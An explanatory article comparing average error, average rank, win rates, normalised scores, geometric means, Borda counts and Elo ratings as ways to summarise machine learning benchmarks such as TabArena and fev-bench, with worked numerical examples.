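# Average rank and average error as summaries of benchmarks with many datasets, and when a top average rank means little

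## Two ways to summarise a table of results

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed collection of datasets on which researchers run competing models under the same rules and record each model's error. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 models and 51 datasets in TabArena, a public benchmark for models that make predictions from spreadsheet-like data. A full table of those results has 1,377 error values. It is hard to pick out the best model from so many numbers, so benchmark authors reduce the table to one number per model and sort the models by it. The two most common choices are the average error and the average rank. They sometimes put different models first, so a reader choosing a model needs to know what each one measures.

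### The table and its two averages

Suppose there are $k$ models and $N$ datasets, and let $e_{ij}$ stand for the error of model $j$ on dataset $i$. Any score will do as long as lower is better: the share of cases a model classifies wrongly, say, or the typical distance between a predicted house price and the real one. The average error of model $j$ is the plain mean of its errors:

$$\bar{e}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_{ij}$$

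For the average rank, one first sorts the models on each dataset separately. The model with the lowest error gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on down to $k$. With $r_{ij}$ for the rank of model $j$ on dataset $i$, the average rank is

$$R_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{ij}$$

and again lower is better.

Tied models each get the mean of the ranks they would otherwise have taken. This rule appears in Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), which benchmark authors usually cite for the whole procedure. Demšar's worked example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. On one dataset, two versions tie behind the winner, so each gets 2.5 instead of a 2 and a 3. On another, all four versions score perfectly, so all four get 2.5. The ranks of $k$ models on a dataset therefore always add up to $k(k+1)/2$, with or without ties.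 *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026), a study of ways to feed numbers into neural networks, uses the same rule.

Average error preserves the size of the gaps between models, but the errors may be in different units. An error in dollars will dominate the average over an error between 0 and 1 unless they are rescaled first. Average rank avoids the problem of units but discards the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 and a lead of 0.2 both count as one place. Unlike raw error, a model's rank also depends on the pool, meaning the set of models in the comparison.

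The terms get mixed up in the literature. Oh (2026), in *Position*, writes that a small gain in mean score "merely indicates a top average rank". Here the phrase means first place by mean score, not the best mean of ranks.

### An example with ten datasets

Suppose model A has slightly lower error than model B on eight datasets and much higher error on the other two. A then has the better average rank, but B can have the lower average error.

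| | Error on datasets 1–8 | Error on datasets 9–10 | Average error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.128 | 1.8 |

A ranks first on eight datasets and second on two, so its average rank is (8 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2, which is clearly better than B's 1.8. But B has the lower average error, because A's error is lower by a total of only 0.08 on the eight datasets where it wins and higher by a total of 0.40 on the two where it loses.

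Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, give a larger example of the same kind, with 40 made-up datasets and accuracy in place of error. One method scores 0.81 against its rival's 0.80 on 30 datasets, and 0.10 against 0.95 on the other ten. A third method is always last. The first method has a better average rank than its rival (1.25 against 1.75) but a lower average accuracy (0.63 against 0.84).

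### What someone might want to know

Both averages describe the ten datasets correctly, but the question "which model is better?" can mean at least three things.

Asking which model is better can mean asking which did better on these datasets. Apart from noise in the individual errors, the table already contains everything relevant to that question. A won eight times, B won twice, and B's wins were large. To name a single winner, we have to choose whether to count wins or add up errors, and collecting more data would not resolve that choice.

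A benchmark can also be used to estimate which model is likelier to win on a new dataset. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, argues that this is a natural use, since people who choose a model for real use will run it on their own data. The simplest estimate is the share of past wins, which is 80% for A. As Painsky states, this assumes that the rankings on different datasets are independent and come from one common distribution. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, similarly treats the datasets as random draws from a larger population of tasks. That assumption is doubtful for most benchmarks, because people choose the datasets by hand and it is rarely clear what population they represent.

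With two models, the average rank is 2 minus the share of wins (A's is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2), so both measures give the same order. With three, they can order the models differently. Painsky imagines three algorithms on five datasets, where one comes first once and second four times, and another comes first twice and third three times. Their average ranks are 1.8 and 2.2, yet the algorithm with the worse average rank has twice as many wins. So a reader who cares only about wins cannot simply choose the model with the best average rank.

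The last reading is how much error one adds by choosing the wrong model. On these numbers, A is more likely to be the better model, but choosing it wrongly adds more error. Choosing A adds 0.20 on a dataset like the last two, while choosing B adds 0.01 on a dataset like the first eight. Over the ten datasets, A's error is on average 0.04 above that of the better model, and B's is 0.008 above. The difference, 0.032, is exactly the gap between the two average errors. TabArena's leaderboard reports a percentage version of this shortfall as "improvability".

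### Statistical terms

All of this comes from ten datasets, and ten others might have given different results. Discussing that risk requires a few statistical terms.

A null hypothesis is an assumption that researchers test, usually that there is no difference. Here it could be that A and B are equally likely to win on each dataset, so the ten results are like ten tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were true. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 112 have at least eight heads or at least eight tails, so the p-value is about 0.11. Researchers call a result significant when the p-value is no higher than a cut-off they chose in advance, nearly always 0.05. Eight wins out of ten are not significant by this test, but nine would be.

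The p-value of 0.11 does not mean there is an 11% chance that A and B are equally good, nor does it prove that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list both misreadings among 25 common errors in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. For *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including people who teach statistical methods. Benchmark authors sometimes assume equality anyway. Tschalzev and colleagues, for example, treat two models as equal on a dataset when a test finds no significant difference, but concede that this is not formally correct.

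Running many tests also raises the chance of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate. Demšar describes a typical paper that compares seven algorithms in all 21 possible pairs. If none of the algorithms really differed and the 21 tests were independent, the family-wise error rate at the 0.05 cut-off would be $1 - 0.95^{21}$, or about 66%. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 21 ≈ 0.0024. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) recommends the correction as a safe and conservative choice. Because it is conservative, it also makes real differences harder to detect.

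A confidence interval is a range of plausible values. The 95% interval for A's chance of winning a dataset contains every value that eight wins out of ten do not rule out at the 0.05 cut-off, and it runs from about 44% to 97%. The "95%" describes the method. Greenland and colleagues explain that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly under valid assumptions, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. The interval is so wide that A could win nearly always or lose slightly more often than it wins.

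Many summaries have no convenient formula for such a range, so researchers use the bootstrap. A bootstrap over datasets draws ten datasets from the original ten with replacement, so dataset 9 might appear three times and dataset 10 not at all. It recomputes the summary on that draw, then repeats both steps many times. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses 1,000 such draws and takes the middle 95% of the results as its interval.

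Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and repeating the training with new seeds shows how much the error varies from run to run. Cross-validation gives several error measurements from one dataset. Researchers split the dataset into equal parts, called folds, train the model on all but one fold, and test it on the fold they left out, repeating this until they have tested on every fold. TabArena uses three folds and, on small datasets, repeats the whole procedure ten times, so each entry in its table for a small dataset is the mean of 30 errors.

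Benchmarks normally average each model's results over the folds before ranking the models, as TabArena does by default and as *ScoringBench* (2026) does for probabilistic predictions from tabular data. Ranking the models on every fold separately would count 30 related measurements as 30 independent datasets. For the same reason, the sample size in a comparison across datasets is the number of datasets, regardless of how many times the models were trained on each.

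### How authors have summarised their tables

Demšar reviewed the 174 papers in the 1999 to 2003 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that compared two or more classifiers by a performance score. Most of them printed a table of results. In the five successive years, 0%, 4%, 6%, 0% and 10% of the papers reported averages over the datasets. Each year, between 26% and 53% made some overall comparison of the classifiers. They usually counted wins and losses or ran t-tests on pairs of models, which check whether the mean difference between two sets of scores is zero. Only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni correction, despite repeated warnings about multiple testing.

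Demšar inferred from the rarity of averages that the community found them meaningless. These figures seem to be weak evidence for that. Ten per cent of the 54 papers from 2003 is about five papers, and an author who left out the average may just have let readers judge the table for themselves.

According to Oh, most public leaderboards now rank models by mean score alone. Some newer benchmarks report several summaries. TabArena's leaderboard showed five in June 2026, including average rank. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, reports both a score for the size of a model's improvement and its average rank, to check that a high score does not come from huge gains on a few tasks.

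Statistical testing has spread less evenly. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, answers yes to its checklist question about error bars and statistical significance, citing a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ more than expected by chance. But *Pushing the Boundary* (2024) surveyed 85 deep-learning studies on predicting how software performs under different settings and found that 79 had run no statistical test.

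Researchers who consider the choice of summary take roughly four positions. Those who favour the average error argue that the size of a failure matters to the people it affects, so the summary should reflect it. Those who favour the average rank, including Demšar, reply that errors on different datasets are seldom on the same scale and that a very poor result on one dataset should not decide the comparison. Others would compare models only in pairs, because adding a third model can change the gap between two models' average ranks. Williams and Painsky propose different methods for directly estimating the quantities of interest, such as the probability that a model wins on a new dataset or the likely size of its advantage.

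## The case for averaging errors

In the ten-dataset example, model B loses to model A on eight datasets but has the lower average error. People who favour the average error think B is the right choice, because the size of a model's errors affects its users. A hospital that forecasts how many beds it will need gains little from cutting its error from 11 beds to 10, but a lot from cutting it from 40 to 20.

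If the datasets are independent draws from some population, the average error $\bar{e}_j$ is also an unbiased estimate of model $j$'s expected error on another dataset from that population. Someone who must use one model for every dataset, and whose losses are proportional to error, should want the model with the lowest expected error. The assumption of random draws is doubtful, but predictions based on the share of past wins depend on it just as much.

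If some datasets matter more than others, the mean can give them more weight. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) averages errors over four tasks from past forecasting competitions, weighting each task's error by the size of its dataset.

Another advantage is that the comparison between two models involves only those two:

$$\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_{iA} - e_{iB}\right)$$

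No other model appears in this formula, so adding or removing competitors cannot change which of A and B comes first, or by how much, whereas it can when ranks are averaged.

### Errors on different scales

All of this assumes that errors on different datasets are commensurable, meaning that an error of 0.1 on one dataset is as bad as an error of 0.1 on another. Demšar argues against averages because this may not hold, quoting Webb's remark from 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". Demšar concludes that if they are not, their averages are meaningless.

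The problem is easiest to see with units. Suppose the models predict weights on dataset 1, and their errors of 0.10 and 0.11 are in kilograms. In grams, a unit 1,000 times smaller, the errors are 100 and 110. The predictions are the same as before, but the average errors become

$$\bar{e}_A = \frac{100 + 7(0.10) + 2(0.40)}{10} = 10.15, \qquad \bar{e}_B = \frac{110 + 7(0.11) + 2(0.20)}{10} \approx 11.12$$

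and A now wins. Dataset 1 supplies about 99% of each total, so the other nine datasets hardly matter. Any conversion factor above 33 would have flipped the winner.

The datasets in a benchmark often have different types of error. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) uses three. For predictions with two possible classes, the error is one minus the AUROC, where the AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For more than two classes, it is the log-loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. For numerical predictions, it is the root mean squared error (RMSE), in the dataset's own units. Oh avoids mixing these errors by analysing the 30 two-class, 8 multiclass and 13 numerical datasets separately, but this leaves few datasets for the multiclass comparison, and the numerical errors are still in different units.

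A shared unit does not fully solve the problem either. An error rate of 5% could be poor for a spam filter and unattainable for a model that predicts which patients will relapse. Demšar makes an exception for closely related problems, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals, where averaging is reasonable.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for correcting the probabilities that a classifier reports. It reports the absolute amount by which each method lowers the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probabilities, compared with leaving the classifier uncorrected. These improvements are on something close to a common scale and could be averaged directly, but the paper's main summary is still the win rate, because it is easy to interpret as the chance of beating a randomly chosen rival on a new experiment.

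Demšar also objects that averages are sensitive to outliers. A total failure on one dataset can outweigh fair results on all the others, and an excellent result on one can make up for generally poor results. In the example, A's combined advantage on the first eight datasets is only 0.08, so a single loss by more than that would have put B ahead. Demšar accepts that people sometimes want this behavior, but thinks we generally prefer models that do well on as many problems as possible.

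Whether this sensitivity is a fault seems to depend on what caused the outlier. If A really has twice B's error on a fifth of the datasets, that will hurt users and the summary should reflect it. If the 0.40 came from a crashed run or a bad default setting, it is weak evidence about the model and should not decide the comparison. The average is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the individual results.

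### Dividing by a fixed baseline

The obvious way to remove the units is to divide each error by the error of a fixed baseline model $\beta$ on the same dataset, giving $e_{ij}/e_{i\beta}$. Converting kilograms to grams multiplies both errors by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. Forecasters often use the Seasonal Naive baseline, which predicts the value from one season earlier, such as last July's sales for this July.

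The choice of mean matters when averaging error ratios, because the arithmetic mean can make each of two models look worse than the other. Suppose model A has half of model B's error on one dataset and double on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. Dividing B's errors by A's gives the same two ratios, so B also looks 25% worse than A. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives a more extreme example in which each of two computers appears 5.05 times as fast as the other, depending on which one is the reference.

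Using a third model as the baseline does not help, because the choice of baseline can decide which model wins. If the baseline has an error of 0.50 on all ten datasets in the example, the mean ratio is 0.32 for A and 0.256 for B, so B wins. If its error is 0.12 on the first eight datasets and 0.70 on the last two, the mean ratios are 0.781 for A and 0.790 for B, so A wins. Dividing by the baseline's error gives more weight to datasets where the baseline does well.

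Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that arithmetic means of normalised benchmark results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean:

$$G_j = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_{ij}}{e_{i\beta}}\right)^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e_{ij}}{e_{i\beta}}\right)$$

With this mean, 0.5 and 2 cancel out to 1. When we divide $G_A$ by $G_B$, the baseline's errors cancel too, so the comparison does not depend on the baseline or on any other model in the pool. In the example,

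$$\frac{G_A}{G_B} = \left[\left(\frac{0.10}{0.11}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.40}{0.20}\right)^{2}\right]^{1/10} \approx 1.064$$

A's errors are typically 6.4% higher than B's, and they stay 6.4% higher if dataset 1 switches to grams.

Webb also used this method, but Demšar calls its usefulness questionable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the geometric mean is essentially an ordinary average of logged scores. Demšar's judgement seems too harsh as far as units are concerned, because a change of units adds the same constant to both models' logged errors, and the constant cancels when the models are compared.

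But the geometric mean does not make errors commensurable in the wider sense, because it treats every halving of error as equally valuable, whether from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Suppose the errors on dataset 1 were 0.001 for A and 0.011 for B instead of 0.10 and 0.11. The gap is still 0.01, and B's average error is still lower by 0.032. But A's error on dataset 1 is now one eleventh of B's, so the ratio of A's geometric mean to B's drops to 0.845 and A wins clearly. If A made no errors on that dataset, its geometric mean would be zero regardless of its other results.

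The choice of error measure can also change the winner. Suppose the first eight errors are RMSEs. If the benchmark had used the mean squared error, which is the RMSE squared, the errors would be 0.01 and 0.0121, the ratio would be 0.986, and A would win with the same predictions.

The geometric mean is also less useful to someone who cares about expected loss because, unlike the arithmetic mean, it doesn't estimate that loss. A model can have a lower geometric mean error than another model and still have a higher total error.

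### Rescaling by the other models

Other repairs use the pool itself as the yardstick. Let $b_i$, $m_i$ and $w_i$ be the best, median and worst errors on dataset $i$, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the models' errors there. Four common choices are:

- min-max scaling, which puts the best model at 0 and the worst at 1: $(e_{ij} - b_i)/(w_i - b_i)$
- the z-score, which counts standard deviations from the mean: $(e_{ij} - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$
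- TabArena's normalised score, where the best model gets 1, the median model gets 0, and anything below 0 counts as 0: $\max\left(0, (m_i - e_{ij})/(m_i - b_i)\right)$
- TabArena's improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than this model's: $100\% \times (e_{ij} - b_i)/e_{ij}$

One then averages the results over datasets. Lower is better for all of these except the normalised score.

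In the example, A's improvability is 0% on the eight datasets it wins and 50% on the other two, so its average is 10%. B's is about 9.1% on the eight datasets and 0% on the other two, which averages to 7.3%, so B wins on average improvability.

With only two models, the other three formulas just count wins, so all three put A first. Whatever the gap, min-max scaling gives the winner 0 and the loser 1, the z-scores are −1 and 1, and the normalised scores are 1 and 0. The formulas retain information about the size of errors only when the pool has at least three models, and then the result depends on which other models are in it.

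To see how much, add a model C with an error of 0.15 on datasets 1–8 and 0.10 on datasets 9–10.

| | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Geometric mean of errors | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| Min-max | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| z-score | −0.60 | 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Normalised score (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
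| Improvability | 10.0% | 7.3% | 15.0% | 17.3% |

Adding C does not change the average error or the geometric mean of A or B, but it moves A ahead of B on improvability. C's low errors on the last two datasets make both A and B look poor there, which shrinks the difference between them.

Min-max scaling has the same weakness at the other end of the range, because it depends on the worst model's error. If C's error on the first eight datasets were 0.30 instead of 0.15, B's min-max average would fall from 0.23 to 0.11 and B would overtake A. There seems to be little reason for a third model's errors to change which of two better models comes out ahead.

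B's normalised score of zero is also strange, since B has the lowest average error of the three (C's is 0.14). B comes second on every dataset, so it is always the median model and scores zero each time. A's bad results lower its score very little, because the formula clips negative values to zero. A would still score 0.80 if its error on the last two datasets were 4.0 instead of 0.40.

TabArena's launch results include an example of clipping. TabPFNv2, a pretrained neural network, could only handle 33 of the 51 datasets. On the rest, Erickson and colleagues filled in the results of a random forest with default settings, a fairly weak baseline. The tuned and ensembled version of TabPFNv2 had the third-highest normalised score but only the eleventh-best average rank, probably because the normalised score counts any below-median result as zero, however bad it is, while the average rank reflects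 how far down the model placed. Erickson and colleagues note that some of their metrics order the models differently because these filled-in results influence them less.

Improvability compresses large failures rather than clipping them. An error twice the best gives 50%, ten times the best gives 90%, and a hundred times the best gives 99%. If the best model makes no errors on a dataset, every model that makes any error gets 100%.

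Improvability does indicate how far the models are from the best known result. Koddenbrock, Lange and colleagues (2026) added it to *RamanBench* for this purpose. They compared 28 models on 77 datasets from Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter laser light. The best model had an average improvability of 19.0%, against 5–9% for the top models on TabArena, and they concluded that there was substantial room for progress. The comparison is suggestive, but the two benchmarks have different pools of models. Many of the Raman datasets are also very small, with a median of 235 measurements, so the lowest of 28 errors on a dataset will partly reflect luck.

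The z-score works better in large pools than the example might suggest. *ScoringBench* ranks models by average z-score, to preserve the size of differences, and by average rank, which is robust to outliers. The two rankings have a mean correlation of about 0.97 across its error measures. The correlation is 0.95 for RMSE and falls to 0.81 for one measure of calibration. With correlations this high, the two methods largely agree about which models are good and which are bad, but they can still disagree about first place, since two leading models can swap positions without changing the correlation much.

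### Dropping the extremes

The interquartile mean deals with outliers by discarding the lowest and highest quarters of a model's errors and averaging the middle half. With ten datasets, a quarter is two and a half values, so it drops the two most extreme errors at each end and gives the third half its usual weight.

In the example, the interquartile mean is 0.10 for A and 0.11 for B. Both datasets on which A does badly are in the discarded quarter, so its mean doesn't reflect them. This is a general problem with trimming, because a model's highest errors tend to come from the hardest datasets, and those may be the ones where the choice of model matters most. Trimming can also discard different datasets for each model, so that their means no longer describe the same problems.

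Trimming does not solve the problem of units either. If dataset 1 is measured in grams, its huge errors fall into the discarded top quarter, and one of A's 0.40 errors returns to its average at half weight. The interquartile means become 0.13 for A and 0.119 for B, so the winner changes again, from A to B. It is therefore safer to put the errors on a common scale before trimming them.

### What current benchmarks do

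Forecasting benchmarks now mostly use the geometric mean of a model's errors relative to a naive forecast's. In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues report this mean, $G_j$, as a skill score, $1 - G_j$, with Seasonal Naive as the baseline. A skill score of 0.3 means that a model's errors are typically 30% lower than the baseline's. Shchur and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the arithmetic mean, lets reciprocal ratios such as 1/2 and 2 cancel, and ranks models the same way whichever baseline is used.

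That last property holds only while every ratio stays between 0.01 and 100, because they clip ratios outside this range to stop extreme values from dominating. When a model crashes or runs out of time, they substitute the error of the baseline, Seasonal Naive, which is a mild penalty for a model that produced no forecast.

Shchur and colleagues also report a win rate, but they added the skill score because the win rate ignores the size of differences and changes when new models join the benchmark. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a newer forecasting benchmark, uses both the win rate and the skill score, with a baseline that repeats the last observed value.

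GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark, covers 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. The paper that introduced it, *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), divided errors by those of Seasonal Naive and added an average rank so that a single dataset could not skew the results. The overall score is now the geometric mean of the ratios, according to *$t_0$* (2026), which presents two forecasting models that score 0.7240 and 0.6865 on one type of error. Since the baseline cancels, dividing one score by the other shows that the better model's errors are typically 5.2% lower.

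The 97 combinations come from only 23 datasets. Some datasets appear with short, medium and long forecasts, so they count several times in the mean. Shchur and colleagues criticise this practice because the repeated tasks are correlated and add little information. For this reason, fev-bench does not repeat a dataset just to vary the forecast length.

TabArena's main summary is Elo, a rating that depends only on which model wins each pairwise contest. Tschalzev and colleagues explain that Elo gives every dataset equal influence and is robust to differences in scale, but acknowledge that it ignores the margin of each win. The secondary metric, improvability, partly makes up for this. Among the tuned and ensembled models in the launch results, LightGBM had a better average rank than CatBoost (9.9 against 11.6) and a higher normalised score (0.452 against 0.433). But CatBoost had the lower improvability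 (7.6% against 8.3%), which means it was closer to the best result on average.

The two fields may differ because of the baselines available to them. Seasonal Naive takes little compute, works on almost any series, and is known to nearly everyone in forecasting. TabArena's default random forest, which already sets the 1,000-point mark on the Elo scale, could serve the same purpose. A geometric mean of error ratios to that forest would summarize all 51 datasets in a way that does not depend on which other models are compared. It would still treat a 10% reduction in log-loss as equal in value to a 10% reduction in RMSE, and there is no obvious reason why they should be equal.

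## The case for averaging ranks

Ranks only compare models within a dataset, so averaging them doesn't require deciding how much a reduction in log-loss is worth in RMSE. If model A has the lowest error on dataset 1, it ranks first there whether the errors are in kilograms or grams. Any other change that preserves the order of the errors also leaves the ranks unchanged. For example, squaring the RMSE on the regression datasets can change which model has the lowest geometric mean error, but it doesn't change any ranks.

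In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue for averaging ranks on benchmarks of language software, whose measures often have different scales and sometimes no upper limit. They invent an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. One system has the lowest total because of a single task with much larger scores, but it has the worst average rank, 2.17 against 1.83 for the best.

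Averaging ranks still requires choosing an error measure, because two measures can order the same models differently. Shchur and colleagues compared 21 forecasting models on fev-bench using two measures. CatBoost came 15th when they scored each model's predicted range of outcomes, and 10th when they scored only its central forecast.

The other main argument is that every dataset has the same influence. Ranks on a dataset always run from 1 to $k$, so one dataset can change a model's average rank by at most $(k-1)/N$ places. If A's error on dataset 9 rose from 0.40 to 4,000, its average rank would still be 1.2. This suits Demšar, who prefers models that do well on as many problems as possible and concludes that "average ranks by themselves provide a fair comparison of the algorithms". *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tabular data, also describes rank-based summaries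 as robust to outliers.

Colombo and colleagues tested this robustness in a simulation of 20 systems with a known true order. They reversed the order on some of the 20 tasks and measured the share of pairs of systems that ended up in the wrong order. With averaged scores, the share passed 75% once they had reversed two to five tasks, depending on the setting. With ranks averaged within each task and then across tasks, it passed 75% only after they had reversed ten or eleven, which is about where the true order no longer holds on most tasks. The test probably favoured ranks, because the simulation could place the systems further apart on reversed tasks than on the others, giving the reversed tasks extra weight in the mean.

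### Average rank and win rate

The average rank has a simple meaning in terms of wins. Suppose that on one dataset $a$ rivals finish ahead of a model and $t$ rivals tie with it. Its rank is then

$$r = 1 + a + \frac{t}{2}$$

It has $k-1$ rivals in all, so if a tie counts as half a win, its number of wins is

$$(k-1) - a - \frac{t}{2} = k - r$$

Dividing by $k-1$ and averaging over the datasets gives the win rate $W_j$, the share of all its contests that model $j$ wins. Rearranging gives the average rank:

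$$W_j = \frac{k - R_j}{k-1}, \qquad R_j = 1 + (k-1)(1 - W_j)$$

The average rank is therefore 1 plus the number of rivals that beat the model on an average dataset. In the ten-dataset example, A wins 80% of its contests with B, and the formula gives the familiar 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for A and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for B. It also works when model C from the previous section joins the pool:

| | Rank on datasets 1–8 | Rank on datasets 9–10 | Contests won, out of 20 | Win rate | Average rank |
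|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 16 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 2.6 |

Shchur and colleagues prove the same identity but prefer to report win rates. A win rate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the meaning of an average rank depends on the number of models, since a rank of 5 is poor among six models and excellent among 50. Chronos-2, the leading model in their results, has a win rate of 91.4% against 20 rivals, which is equivalent to an average rank of 2.7, so an average of 1.7 rivals beat it on each dataset.

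The identity depends on how a benchmark handles ties. CalArena's formula, as Berta and colleagues give it, counts only outright wins, so neither of two tied models would get credit for the comparison, and the identity would fail.

The average rank measures a model's win rate, or how often it beat the others in this pool on these datasets. This is one way to decide which model did better on the benchmark, but it is less useful for predicting which model will win on a new dataset. Even if the datasets are random draws, the win rate estimates the chance of beating one randomly chosen rival, which can be quite different from the chance of beating all of them. The average rank also doesn't measure how much error choosing the wrong model adds.

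Weighting every dataset equally is also a choice, since a benchmark may contain many datasets of one kind. Shchur and colleagues recalculated their win rates twice, first giving equal weight to each of seven subject areas, then to each of six data frequencies, such as hourly or monthly. Chronos-2 stayed first with about 91% each time. Balancing the frequencies raised an ensemble of statistical models from 45.5% to 52.7% and lowered TFT, a neural network, from 51.4% to 45.5%, which put the ensemble ahead of TFT.

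Researchers can also rank the models before averaging over repeated runs. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks models on each of TabArena's train-test splits, then averages those ranks within each dataset and then across datasets. Each dataset still counts equally, but a model that beats its rival on 16 of 30 splits gets credit for about half a win instead of a whole one.

### Datasets as voters

Averaging ranks is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method from 1781. Each voter ranks the $k$ candidates and gives $k-1$ points to the first, $k-2$ to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. If the datasets are the voters and the models are the candidates, a model with rank $r$ on a dataset gets $k - r$ points, one for each of the other models it beats. Over $N$ datasets, a model with average rank $R_j$ gets $N(k - R_j)$ points, so the Borda count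 and the average rank always give the same order. In the example with three models, A gets 16 points, B gets 10 and C gets 4.

The Borda count, which Painsky presents as a weighted alternative to the average rank, is the same measure on a different scale, because its weights fall by one point with each place.

Colombo and colleagues chose the Borda count as a quick approximation to another voting rule, the Kemeny consensus, which picks the order that disagrees with the datasets' own rankings on as few pairs of models as possible. The Kemeny consensus is generally impractical to compute when there are many models, but the Borda order has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) also applies voting rules to benchmarks and reports that they are more robust than the mean.

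Several large benchmarks use these methods. *MMTEB* (2025) compares embedding models, which turn text in many languages into lists of numbers that computers can compare. It treats each task as a voter and ranks the models by Borda count, and it also reports average scores. The tasks in such benchmarks use different measures, so *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) warns that the ranking depends critically on how one combines the results.

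HELM, a Stanford benchmark for language models, uses the mean win rate. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes 16 core scenarios and seven categories of measures. *VHELM* (2024), a version that tests 22 models on images and text, combines the share of exactly correct answers, grades from another AI model and the share of toxic outputs. A plain average of these would be hard to interpret, and VHELM's results table puts the mean win rate first. But Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, reports results on HELM's Arabic leaderboard by mean score.

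Win rates may also be harder to manipulate. A developer can cheat by training a model on the benchmark's own data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task puts the model at the top of that task. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 language tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under win rates and 13 under mean scores. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 44.5 and 16.

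This is probably because the best model beats most of its rivals on most tasks, so its win rate is close to 100%, while its mean score is further from the maximum. A rival with very high scores on half the tasks may overtake the best model's mean score but not its win rate.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

TabArena's main summary, Elo, is a rating system that chess players use. Each model has a rating $\theta$, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other:

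$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\theta_B - \theta_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance, and a lead of 200 means about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, who described it in 1952.

Fitting the rating model to a benchmark means finding the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so one rating has to be fixed, and TabArena sets its default random forest at 1,000. With only two models being compared, the fitted win probability equals the observed win rate. A beat B eight times and lost twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and A's lead is $400 \log_{10} 4 \approx 241$ points.

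With three models, an exact fit may not exist. In the example, A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, each on eight of the ten datasets. If A led B by 241 points and B led C by 241, A would have odds of 16 to 1 against C, a 94% chance of winning, but it won only 80% of the time. The best compromise puts A 169 points above B and B 169 points above C, which gives A a predicted 73% chance of beating B and an 87% chance of beating C.

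Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to 1.6 wins per dataset, which is exactly what A achieved. This is a general property of the best fit. For every model, the predicted number of wins equals the actual number:

$$\sum_{m \neq j} P(j \text{ beats } m) = (k-1)W_j = k - R_j$$

Shchur and colleagues use this property to prove that ratings and average ranks put the models in the same order. Suppose model X has a higher rating than model Y. Then X has a better chance than Y against every other model, and a better than even chance against Y, so its predicted number of wins is higher. Since each model's predicted and actual wins are equal, X also has the higher win rate and the better average rank. The proof needs finite ratings, which a model that won every contest would not have.

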